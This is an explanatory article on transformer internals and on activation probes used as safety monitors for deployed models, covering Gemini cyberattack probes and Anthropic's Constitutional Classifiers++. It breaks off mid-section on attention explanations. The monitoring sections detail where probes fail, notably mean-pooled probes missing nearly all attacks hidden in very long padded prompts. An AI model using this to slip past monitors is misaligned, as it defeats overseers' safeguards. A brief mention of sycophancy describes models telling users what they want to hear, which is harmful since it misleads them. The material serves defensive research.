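# Where to read and intervene inside a transformer: the residual stream, attention, feed-forward layers, encoders and cross-attention

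## How information moves through a transformer and where it can be tapped

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks, and uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

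Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record or overwrite its activations. Researchers do this to learn how the model arrives at an answer, and developers do it to monitor a model in use or change its behaviour without retraining it. Both have to pick a site, which is a named point in the computation. A typical block has about ten sites, and how the block works determines what each one holds.

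In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described transformers in the way most of this field now does. Each token position carries one vector through the whole model, and every layer adds its output to that vector. They named the vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector, called the embedding, and everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself performs no computation. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

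### One token through one block

A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Write xᵢ for the residual stream of token i as it enters the block. In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the block makes two updates, first to a mid-block value mᵢ and then to the block's output yᵢ:

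mᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

yᵢ = mᵢ + FeedForward(mᵢ)

The next block then takes yᵢ as its input. Only attention moves information between positions, because it takes in the streams of other positions, while the feed-forward layer takes in only one position's stream. If the word "not" changes what the model computes at a later word, some attention head carried that information there. The feed-forward layer can still respond to context, but only to context that attention has already brought into that position's stream.

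An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own four weight matrices. Three of them turn a stream vector into a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

The head then compares the query at position i with the key at every permitted position j:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head ),  for j ≤ i

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of the head's width, d_head, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. These are the attention weights. Last, the head averages the values with those weights and maps the result back to the width of the stream with its fourth matrix, the output projection:

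headᵢ = ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ ) W_O

The output of the attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs. Textbooks usually present this step as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the two calculations are equivalent. Researchers can therefore record or remove a single head's output without disturbing the others.

In their rewriting, a head's queries and keys determine which positions it draws from, while its values and output projection determine what it copies from them. The attention weights therefore show only which positions the head draws from.

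The feed-forward layer is simpler:

FeedForward(mᵢ) = g( mᵢ W_in ) W_out

Here W_in expands the stream into more hidden units, called neurons, typically four times the stream's width, and g is a non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately. A common choice for g, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron has one column of W_in, which determines the pattern it responds to, and one row of W_out, which is the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Many recent models use a gated version, in which a second matrix produces a multiplier for each neuron.

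The equations leave out normalisation. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, current models make a rescaled copy of the residual stream. They either subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, or divide by the root mean square, which requires less computation. The layer takes this copy as input and adds its output to the original stream. A classifier trained on the raw stream may therefore fail on the normalised copy, and vice versa.

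Older models encode position by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and altering model components, modern models typically use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. In these models, the residual stream that enters the first block contains no information about word order.

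After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary token. A softmax then converts the results, called logits, into probabilities.

### The causal mask and the three families

The condition j ≤ i in the attention formula is the causal mask. A model trained to predict the next token learns from every position in a text at once, so if position 5 could attend to position 6, the model could copy that token instead of predicting it. Before the softmax, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every pair with j > i, which makes its attention weight zero. The same method excludes the padding tokens added to short inputs.

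The causal mask lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The film was not good", the model computes the same activations at "film" whatever words follow. Classifying a whole prompt from one position therefore requires using the last, because no other position has access to all of it. Similarly, an edit at position i can alter the computation only at i and later positions. Because activations at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, the model can store their keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them for each new token.

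Three families of transformer differ in how they use the mask.

- Encoder-only models, of which BERT is the best known, have no causal mask. Every position can attend to the whole input, so the stream at "film" can contain information about "not good". These models produce representations of a text and do not continue it.
- Decoder-only models apply the mask everywhere and generate text one token at a time. GPT-3 and Llama belong here, and so does most of the research on sites.
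- Encoder-decoder models have both parts. The original transformer of 2017 was one, designed for translation. Its encoder processes the source sentence without a causal mask, and its decoder generates the translation under one. An extra attention layer in each decoder block, cross-attention, takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

Ferrando and colleagues judge that most of what they report on decoder-only models remains relevant to the other two families. The equations differ for BERT, however. Its blocks normalise after each addition rather than before each layer, according to the page *transformer_lens.components* in the documentation of TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing activations. Each block therefore outputs a rescaled sum, so subtracting its input from its output does not give what its layers added.

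### The sites in order

The table follows the computation through one decoder block, where T is the number of tokens, d the width of the stream, H the number of heads and d_ff the number of neurons. The last column gives the size for a ten-token input to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with d = 768, H = 12, d_ff = 3,072 and heads of width 64.

| Site | What it contains | Shape | GPT-2 small, 10 tokens |
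|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | Everything added so far, xᵢ | T × d | 10 × 768 |
| Queries, keys, values | The stream projected for each head | T × H × d_head, each | 10 × 12 × 64, each |
| Attention weights | How much each position draws from each other one | H × T × T | 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Single-head output | What one head adds to the stream | T × d per head | 10 × 768 per head |
| Attention output | The sum over all heads | T × d | 10 × 768 |
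| Mid-block stream | Block input plus attention output, mᵢ | T × d | 10 × 768 |
| Neurons | Hidden units after the non-linear function | T × d_ff | 10 × 3,072 |
| Feed-forward output | What the feed-forward layer adds | T × d | 10 × 768 |
| Block output | The sum of it all, yᵢ | T × d | 10 × 768 |

Activations at many of these sites have the same shape, so code that confuses two sites runs without an error. The TransformerLens documentation could cause this mistake, because *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` both as the output of the attention layer and as the residual stream after attention. These two vectors differ by the block input. One can tell which of them a recording holds by adding the feed-forward output to it. The sum equals the block output if the recording is the residual stream after attention, but lacks the block input if it is the attention output.

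The value of a single neuron can also have a meaning of its own, because the function g acts on each neuron separately. The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that one has to look in the stream for directions that combine many coordinates, and that finding them takes special methods.

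Newer designs change some rows of the table. The survey lists grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so there are fewer sets to record than heads. DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values into a smaller joint vector. It also replaces the single feed-forward layer with a set of alternatives (a "mixture of experts") and sends each token to only a few of them, so a given neuron has no activation for most tokens.

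Hyper-connections change the stream itself more radically, by giving every position several parallel streams. Learned weights combine the streams into a single input for each layer, distribute the layer's output among them, and mix the streams with one another. "The residual stream after block 12" then names a set of vectors, and anyone working on such a model also has to choose which of them to read or change. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. To see how much the choice of stream matters, they trained a 781-million-parameter model with four. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the resulting shift in next-token probabilities the restoration undid. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82.4 per cent of the shift on average over the layers, while restoring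 stream 1 undid only 66.6 per cent, although the two held similar representations. These results come from one small, weak model, which passed the researchers' knowledge check on just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

### Reading and intervening

Reading a site means recording its activations without changing the computation, while intervening means replacing those activations and running the rest of the model on the new values. Five methods recur throughout the literature.

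A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from the activations at a site. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate stream vector by the model's own output matrix, which gives the tokens the model would rank highest if it skipped all remaining blocks. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and measures the change in the output. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Inserting a feed-forward output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

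Ablation and patching can serve both diagnosis and control. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same operation can be used to find a responsible component or to suppress an unwanted behaviour. Probes and the logit lens only read activations. A probe with high accuracy shows that the information is present at a site, but the model may not use it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream is only two numbers wide, and ignore normalisation. A token enters the block with the stream (1, 0). One attention head gives half its weight to an earlier token, from which it copies the vector (0, 4), and half to the token itself, from which it copies (0, 0). The attention output is therefore (0, 2), and the mid-block stream is (1, 2). The feed-forward layer then adds (1, −2), and the block output is

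(1, 0) + (0, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0).

The second coordinate held what attention brought over from the earlier token. A probe can find it in the attention output or the mid-block stream, but not in the block output, because the feed-forward layer has cancelled it. Something similar may happen in real models. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads clear space in the stream. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the pattern they respond to.

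The recorded vectors are not enough to determine whether the model uses the information that attention brought in, because at least two different feed-forward layers, both using ReLU, are consistent with them.

In the first, one neuron responds to the first coordinate and adds (1, 0) per unit of activation, while a second neuron responds to the second coordinate and adds (0, −1) per unit. On (1, 2) their activations are 1 and 2, so together they add (1, −2) and the block output is (2, 0). If the attention output is ablated, the mid-block stream becomes (1, 0), the second neuron's activation drops to 0, and the block output is still (2, 0), so the information from the earlier token had no effect on anything downstream of this position.

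The alternative feed-forward layer has a single neuron, which responds to the second coordinate and adds (½, −1) per unit of activation. On (1, 2), it also adds (1, −2). With attention ablated, the neuron's activation is zero and the block outputs (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). The model did use the information in this case, because the feed-forward layer converted it into a change in the first coordinate and erased the original.

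Every stream vector and layer output in the table of sites is the same in both cases, so a probe on any of them would score the same. Only the intervention distinguishes a model that discards the information from one that uses it.

### Additive updates, non-linear effects

The updates in the block equations are additions, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". Others have taken this as a reason to trust methods such as the logit lens and steering. John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He grants that the stream at any depth is a sum of what the layers have added, but argues that the terms of that sum depend on one another. Adding a vector v to the stream after block 5 changes the input to every later layer, and so changes what each of them adds. The change passes through the non-linear function in the feed-forward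 layers, through normalisation, and through attention, which also draws on other positions. He attributes most of the trouble to the non-linear function and normalisation.

The single-neuron layer from the example shows the effect. Adding (0, 3) to the mid-block stream changes it to (1, 5). The neuron's activation rises to 5, it adds (2.5, −5), and the block output moves from (2, 0) to (3.5, 0), so a push along the second coordinate changes only the first coordinate of the output. Subtracting (0, 3) instead makes the mid-block stream (1, −1), which leaves the neuron at zero and the output at (1, −1). The two pushes change the output by (1.5, 0) and (−1, −1), whereas in a linear system opposite pushes would produce opposite changes.

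Both sides accept the same equations, and much of their disagreement comes from using the sum for different purposes. Once a run has finished, its activations and the factors by which normalisation scaled each vector are fixed, so one can split the final logits exactly into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward layers. Barez and colleagues defend the additive picture on this ground, for a fixed input. Hewitt is concerned with edits to an activation, and the sum does not predict their effect once the later layers recompute their outputs.

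Hewitt's objection also covers the logit lens. The model applies its output matrix to the stream after the last block, where the logits are a linear function of the normalised vector. Using that matrix at an earlier layer assumes that the later blocks preserve the meaning of each direction, which nothing in the architecture guarantees. Hewitt does not deny that additive edits often work. He suggests that training may favour functions in which they do, since residual connections make such functions easy to learn. But he wants each method judged by its measured results, such as steering that works better than prompting.

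## Reading the residual stream: which layer and which token

Most published monitors read the residual stream. Because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, a probe there can use information from any earlier head or neuron, and the developer doesn't need to know which one produced it. The stream also has the same width at every layer, so the same probe code works at any depth, and it is easy to compare layers or join several. The model already computes these vectors when it handles a request, so the probe adds little computation.

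Reading the sum has drawbacks too. A probe gets only the total, not the separate terms, and the direction that marks a dangerous request may overlap with directions for topic or grammar. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one wrote, as the feed-forward layer did in the two-dimensional example.

Building a monitor on the residual stream requires choosing which layers to record, which tokens to use, how to combine the tokens' scores into one, and how high that score must be to trigger an alarm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made these choices for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 blocks. They wanted to detect conversations in which the model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice.

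### Choosing the layer and the tokens

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations that GPT-4o had written and labelled. They chose a layer by cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts, training a probe on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. Accuracy rose with depth until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier run of the same procedure. Because they compared layers with one simple probe on synthetic data, a different layer might be best for another probe or for real traffic.

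The better probes used every token, while the probe that used only the last token did consistently poorly on the six outside datasets. The causal mask gives only the last position access to the whole prompt, but a position can have access to information that no attention head has copied there. Heads learn to copy what helps predict later tokens, which may not include an overall judgement of how much is at stake.

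### Combining the scores

Let xⱼ be the stream vector of token j at the chosen layer, and n the number of tokens. A linear probe learns one weight vector w and gives each token the score w · xⱼ. Averaging the scores gives the mean-pooled probe, and taking the highest gives the maximum probe:

mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

maximum = maxⱼ w · xⱼ

An attention probe learns two vectors, q and v:

attention = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ),  where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

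Here v determines how strongly a token points towards an alarm, and q determines how much that token counts. Both belong to the probe and are separate from the model's attention heads. In each case the probe adds a constant to the result, then converts the sum into a probability with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

McKenzie and colleagues compared these forms by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. On their development data, the attention probe had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95, and the mean-pooled probe scored nearly as high. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, which favours methods that use all tokens. The maximum probe nearly matched the others on a set of medical dialogues, where single words may have been enough to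 tell the two classes apart.

None of these conversations was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Averaging fails when the signal fills a small part of a much longer input. Suppose a probe gives each of 50 harmful tokens a score of +10 and every harmless token −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is +4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful content.

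An attention probe has less of this problem, but its weights also have to sum to one. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, a difference of 5 in q · xⱼ, the 50 harmful tokens receive 99 per cent of the weight in the short prompt and 0.8 per cent in the long one. The maximum score is +10 in both prompts, but using the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because each extra token is another chance of a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the rest, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm 59 per cent of the time.

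The threshold can matter as much as the form of the probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected just 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model they tried as a classifier. They recommend using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm triggers a closer check that the user doesn't notice.

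### One layer and very long prompts: the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind ran into the dilution problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which informed the probes now running on Gemini in production. The team recorded the residual stream of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one layer, halfway through the model. Most of their probes pass each token's vector through a small two-layer network before scoring it.

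They trained on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested on prompts padded with code from software repositories. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives results for the main designs and, for comparison, for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
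| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling attention windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed seven in eight. The attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts in Kramár and colleagues' own figures, although they write at one point that it triggers too often on long inputs.

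Their MultiMax probe replaces the attention average with a maximum. With yⱼ for the transformed vector of token j, and one learned vector v_h for each of several heads, it computes

MultiMax = Σ_h maxⱼ ( v_h · yⱼ )

Taking the maximum removes the dilution but, as expected, produces false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

The probe they selected for further experiments slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and outputs the highest average. Tokens in a harmful passage then share weight only with nearby tokens, however long the prompt is. A single odd token also usually has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens.

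The last column depends on how serious the developers considered each kind of error. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. They then chose each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on separate validation data. As a result, the attention probe has a lower error than MultiMax even though it missed 88 per cent of the long attacks. A developer who cared more about missed attacks would rank MultiMax above the attention probe.

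When Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with resampled training runs, the selected probe beat the mean-pooled and ordinary attention probes in more than 99 per cent of cases. The best new designs performed indistinguishably from one another. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced one of these designs and arrived at its MultiMax-like form by itself.

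Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the recorded activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The ordinary attention probe may still be the best choice when inputs in use resemble those in training. It practically tied for first place on a set of public classification tasks that met this condition.

Finally, they combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When the cascade sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

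### All layers and a running score: Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic made the opposite choice of layers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, here about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a linear probe monitors the whole exchange and updates its score while the model writes its answer. For each token t, the probe joins the activation vectors from all L layers into one long vector:

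zₜ = W · [ xₜ⁽¹⁾ ; xₜ⁽²⁾ ; … ; xₜ⁽ᴸ⁾ ] + b

A single stray score could stop a harmless answer, so during training they averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens. In use, they replaced this window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average. The moving average serves the same purpose but stores only one number between tokens.

They also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The difficulty is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful later. An ordinary loss would train the probe to call the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on a probability of one half. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token by the smoothed score z̄ₜ:

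Loss = Σₜ wₜ · error(y, z̄ₜ),  where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and the error is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Tokens with low scores now have almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without being penalised for harmful content that comes later. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange has a large weight, so it incurs a large penalty. This weighting suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

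They tested probes trained on Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get past the model's safeguards. They shortened these to at most 20,000 tokens and set each threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of user chats. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. In a separate comparison, probes with neither the smoothing nor the weighted loss did worst, and using either one alone helped.

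The block equations suggest two reasons why more layers might help. A probe on several layers can still read a signal that a later layer has erased. It can also read what one block added, by giving that block's output the weights w and the previous block's output the weights −w. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this explanation. Block outputs also would not reveal a signal that appears and disappears within a single block.

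In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this system still uses the probe's score after the classifier has run. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges.

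### Why the two designs do not conflict

Kramár and colleagues compared different forms of probe at a fixed layer, and they list the missing comparison with all-layer probes among their limitations. Their Gemini results show that a mid-depth layer holds enough information for a probe to rival a prompted language model on the weighted error, but not whether using more layers would help. Cunningham and colleagues did vary the number of layers.

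The tasks also differed, since the Gemini probes screen prompts of up to a million tokens, while Anthropic's tests stopped at 20,000 and included the model's answers. For million-token training prompts, the data from one layer was already too large for memory, and recording every layer would multiply it. Anthropic's probe avoids much of this problem because it doesn't need such long prompts for training, and in use, it can discard each token's vectors after scoring them.

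Both papers use a moving average, but their results differ. In the Gemini tests, the probe with a moving average caught nearly all long attacks but also flagged 13.55 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75.41 per cent of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues trained that probe with mean pooling and added the moving average afterwards, giving half the weight to the newest token. Anthropic trained its probe on smoothed scores, with a loss that penalises isolated alarms. This difference in training could explain much of the gap, though the models and data also differed.

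For a new monitor, the evidence supports choosing a combination rule that suits the longest inputs it will receive, and testing all layers if storage allows. Neither paper tested an all-layer probe with rolling attention windows, which would combine the two approaches.

### Reading the stream as words

Probes find only what their developers thought to label. The lens methods require no labelled examples and turn a stream vector into a ranked list of words. If h is the stream at layer ℓ and W_U is the model's output matrix, the three main versions compute the following scores, leaving out normalisation:

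logit lens: h W_U

tuned lens: ( h A_ℓ + b_ℓ ) W_U

Jacobian lens: h J_ℓ W_U

The logit lens relies on directions keeping their meaning through the later blocks. This assumption is reasonable in late layers but often fails in early ones. The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by learning a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for each layer, trained so that the lens reproduces the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Barez and colleagues point out that a lens trained to predict the output can skip the intermediate steps that a reader hoped to see.

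For the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derived the matrix from the model's own computation. They measured how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final stream at t and at every later position t′, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

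The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Averaging over prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one particular context. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although none of this appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly". A probe for what the model is working on could therefore do worse at the end of the model than in the middle. This switch alone does not prove that the calculation had left the stream, because the lens ranks words by their effect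 on the output.

The lens's readouts were also noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and Barez and colleagues report that they are most informative from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so a concept whose name spans several tokens may show up as an ambiguous fragment or not at all.

The lens also leaves out most of the stream, which is a more serious limit for monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the vectors formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation in this space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category, then replaced that item's representation with that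 of another item. Changing only the J-space part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large change to the remainder.

The model also uses information that the lens does not display. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with a word in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented the concept. A trained probe can use directions outside the J-space, but it needs labelled examples of the concept.

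Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers. They judged the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for studying intermediate steps. Their main results come from Anthropic's models. The article *J-Space*, published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

### Models that describe activations

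Activation verbalisers use a language model to describe an activation in sentences, which can express ideas that a list of single words cannot, such as "the user wants a boastful reply". Barez and colleagues describe two approaches. One of them, Patchscopes, gives the model a new prompt, such as the pairs "cat → cat" and "hello → hello" followed by a placeholder. It replaces the activation at the placeholder with the recorded vector, and the model's continuation serves as the description. Patchscopes requires no training, but the inserted vector can put the model in a state unlike any that occurs in normal use, which may distort or lose part of the information.

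LatentQA instead trains a model, called the verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. In one training example, the target model processes an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its reply. The verbaliser receives an activation from that run and a question about how the assistant will respond, and learns to answer that the reply will convey self-assured victory. If the training data has too little variety, the verbaliser may memorise superficial links between activations and answers. Newer versions such as Activation Oracles use broader data to reduce this problem.

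A verbaliser's description can be fluent and correct but still misleading, because the verbaliser may recover the original prompt from the activation and then infer the answer from the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common in existing verbalisers. One check is to give a second model only the prompt and ask it the same questions. If it answers equally well, the verbaliser's accuracy is no evidence that it found anything in the activation beyond the prompt.

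## Reading attention: weights, head outputs and the key-value cache

A probe on the residual stream can show that a position holds some information, but not which earlier tokens it came from. To find the source, one has to look at the attention layers and read a head's weights, its output, or the keys and values cached for later tokens. These readings often conflict, since a head can put nearly all its weight on a token but copy almost nothing from it.

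### Matching and copying

To separate the positions a head draws from and what it copies from them, Elhage and colleagues multiplied its four weight matrices in pairs:

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_head,  where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ( xⱼ W_OV ),  where W_OV = W_V W_O

The matrix W_QK, called the query-key (QK) circuit, takes the stream vectors of two tokens and returns the matching score used to compute the weight aᵢⱼ. The matrix W_OV, called the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head would copy from token j if it gave that token all its weight.

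Reading the products, rather than queries and keys separately, avoids the problem that a key's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. One could multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix and undo the change in W_K without altering any score. Rotary position embeddings restrict which matrices would work but do not remove the problem.

Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with small models that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers. In one-layer models, they found errors that follow from the split between matching and copying. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends to "keep", while the information it copies from "keep" is the same in both cases and makes both endings more likely.

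### Induction heads, step by step

With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just reached a second "D".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "urs" attended to the token before it and copied information about "D" into the stream at "urs".
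2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "D" forms a query that matches positions preceded by "D". The key at "urs" now contains that information, so "urs" gets a high score.
3. The head's value-output circuit copies the identity of "urs" to the current position and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. An earlier head can also change the queries (Q-composition) or the values (V-composition). In V-composition, the later head passes on what the earlier head copied, so the pair moves information between two positions that neither head's attention weights connect directly.

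The researchers tested their account by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though ordinary word statistics could not help. The researchers also report finding many induction heads in large models, built from the same two parts.

The induction head's attention weights correctly show that the prediction came from "urs", but they don't show the other half of the mechanism, which is a head in an earlier layer that the match depended on.

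### Weight times length

Attention weights are also a poor guide to how much each token contributes to a head's output. The head adds up the vectors aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_OV), so a token's contribution depends on the length of its transformed vector, xⱼ W_OV, as well as on its weight, aᵢⱼ. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and proposed measuring the length of the whole product.

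Take a head that gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first token's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 5, the contributions are

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The token with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much. The vector lengths in this example are made up, but real ones vary a lot too. In one head of BERT-base, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Across the model, common words had shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06), so a map of the weights would not show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words.

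The length of a token's weighted vector is also an imperfect measure of its contribution, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Ferrando and colleagues describe an alternative that scores each token by how close its weighted vector is to the head's total output.

One can calculate a head's direct contribution to the logits exactly after a run, but this leaves out effects that pass through later layers. A previous-token head may therefore score close to zero even though an induction head depends on it. Researchers also train probes on individual heads' outputs to choose which heads to intervene on, for example to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

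### Attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no position matches the query. In that case, trained heads often give most of their weight to an attention sink, a token from which they copy very little.

In BERT, the separator that marks the end of a passage plays this role. It receives very large weights, and earlier researchers had suspected that attending to it amounts to doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found evidence for this: the separator's contributions were small, and its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06.

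In decoders, the sink is usually the first token, the only one that every position can attend to under the causal mask. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads attend to it when the current token had not occurred before, and *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the same pattern. Raw weights can therefore make the start of the prompt look important when the head has found no match. Scaling each weight by the length of the value vector removes most of this effect.

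Deleting an attention sink from the cache can still do damage, because the softmax spreads its weight over the remaining tokens. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and that token is removed, the weight on each remaining token becomes ten times as large.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention maps became popular as explanations because they look like highlighted text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for using them this way. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

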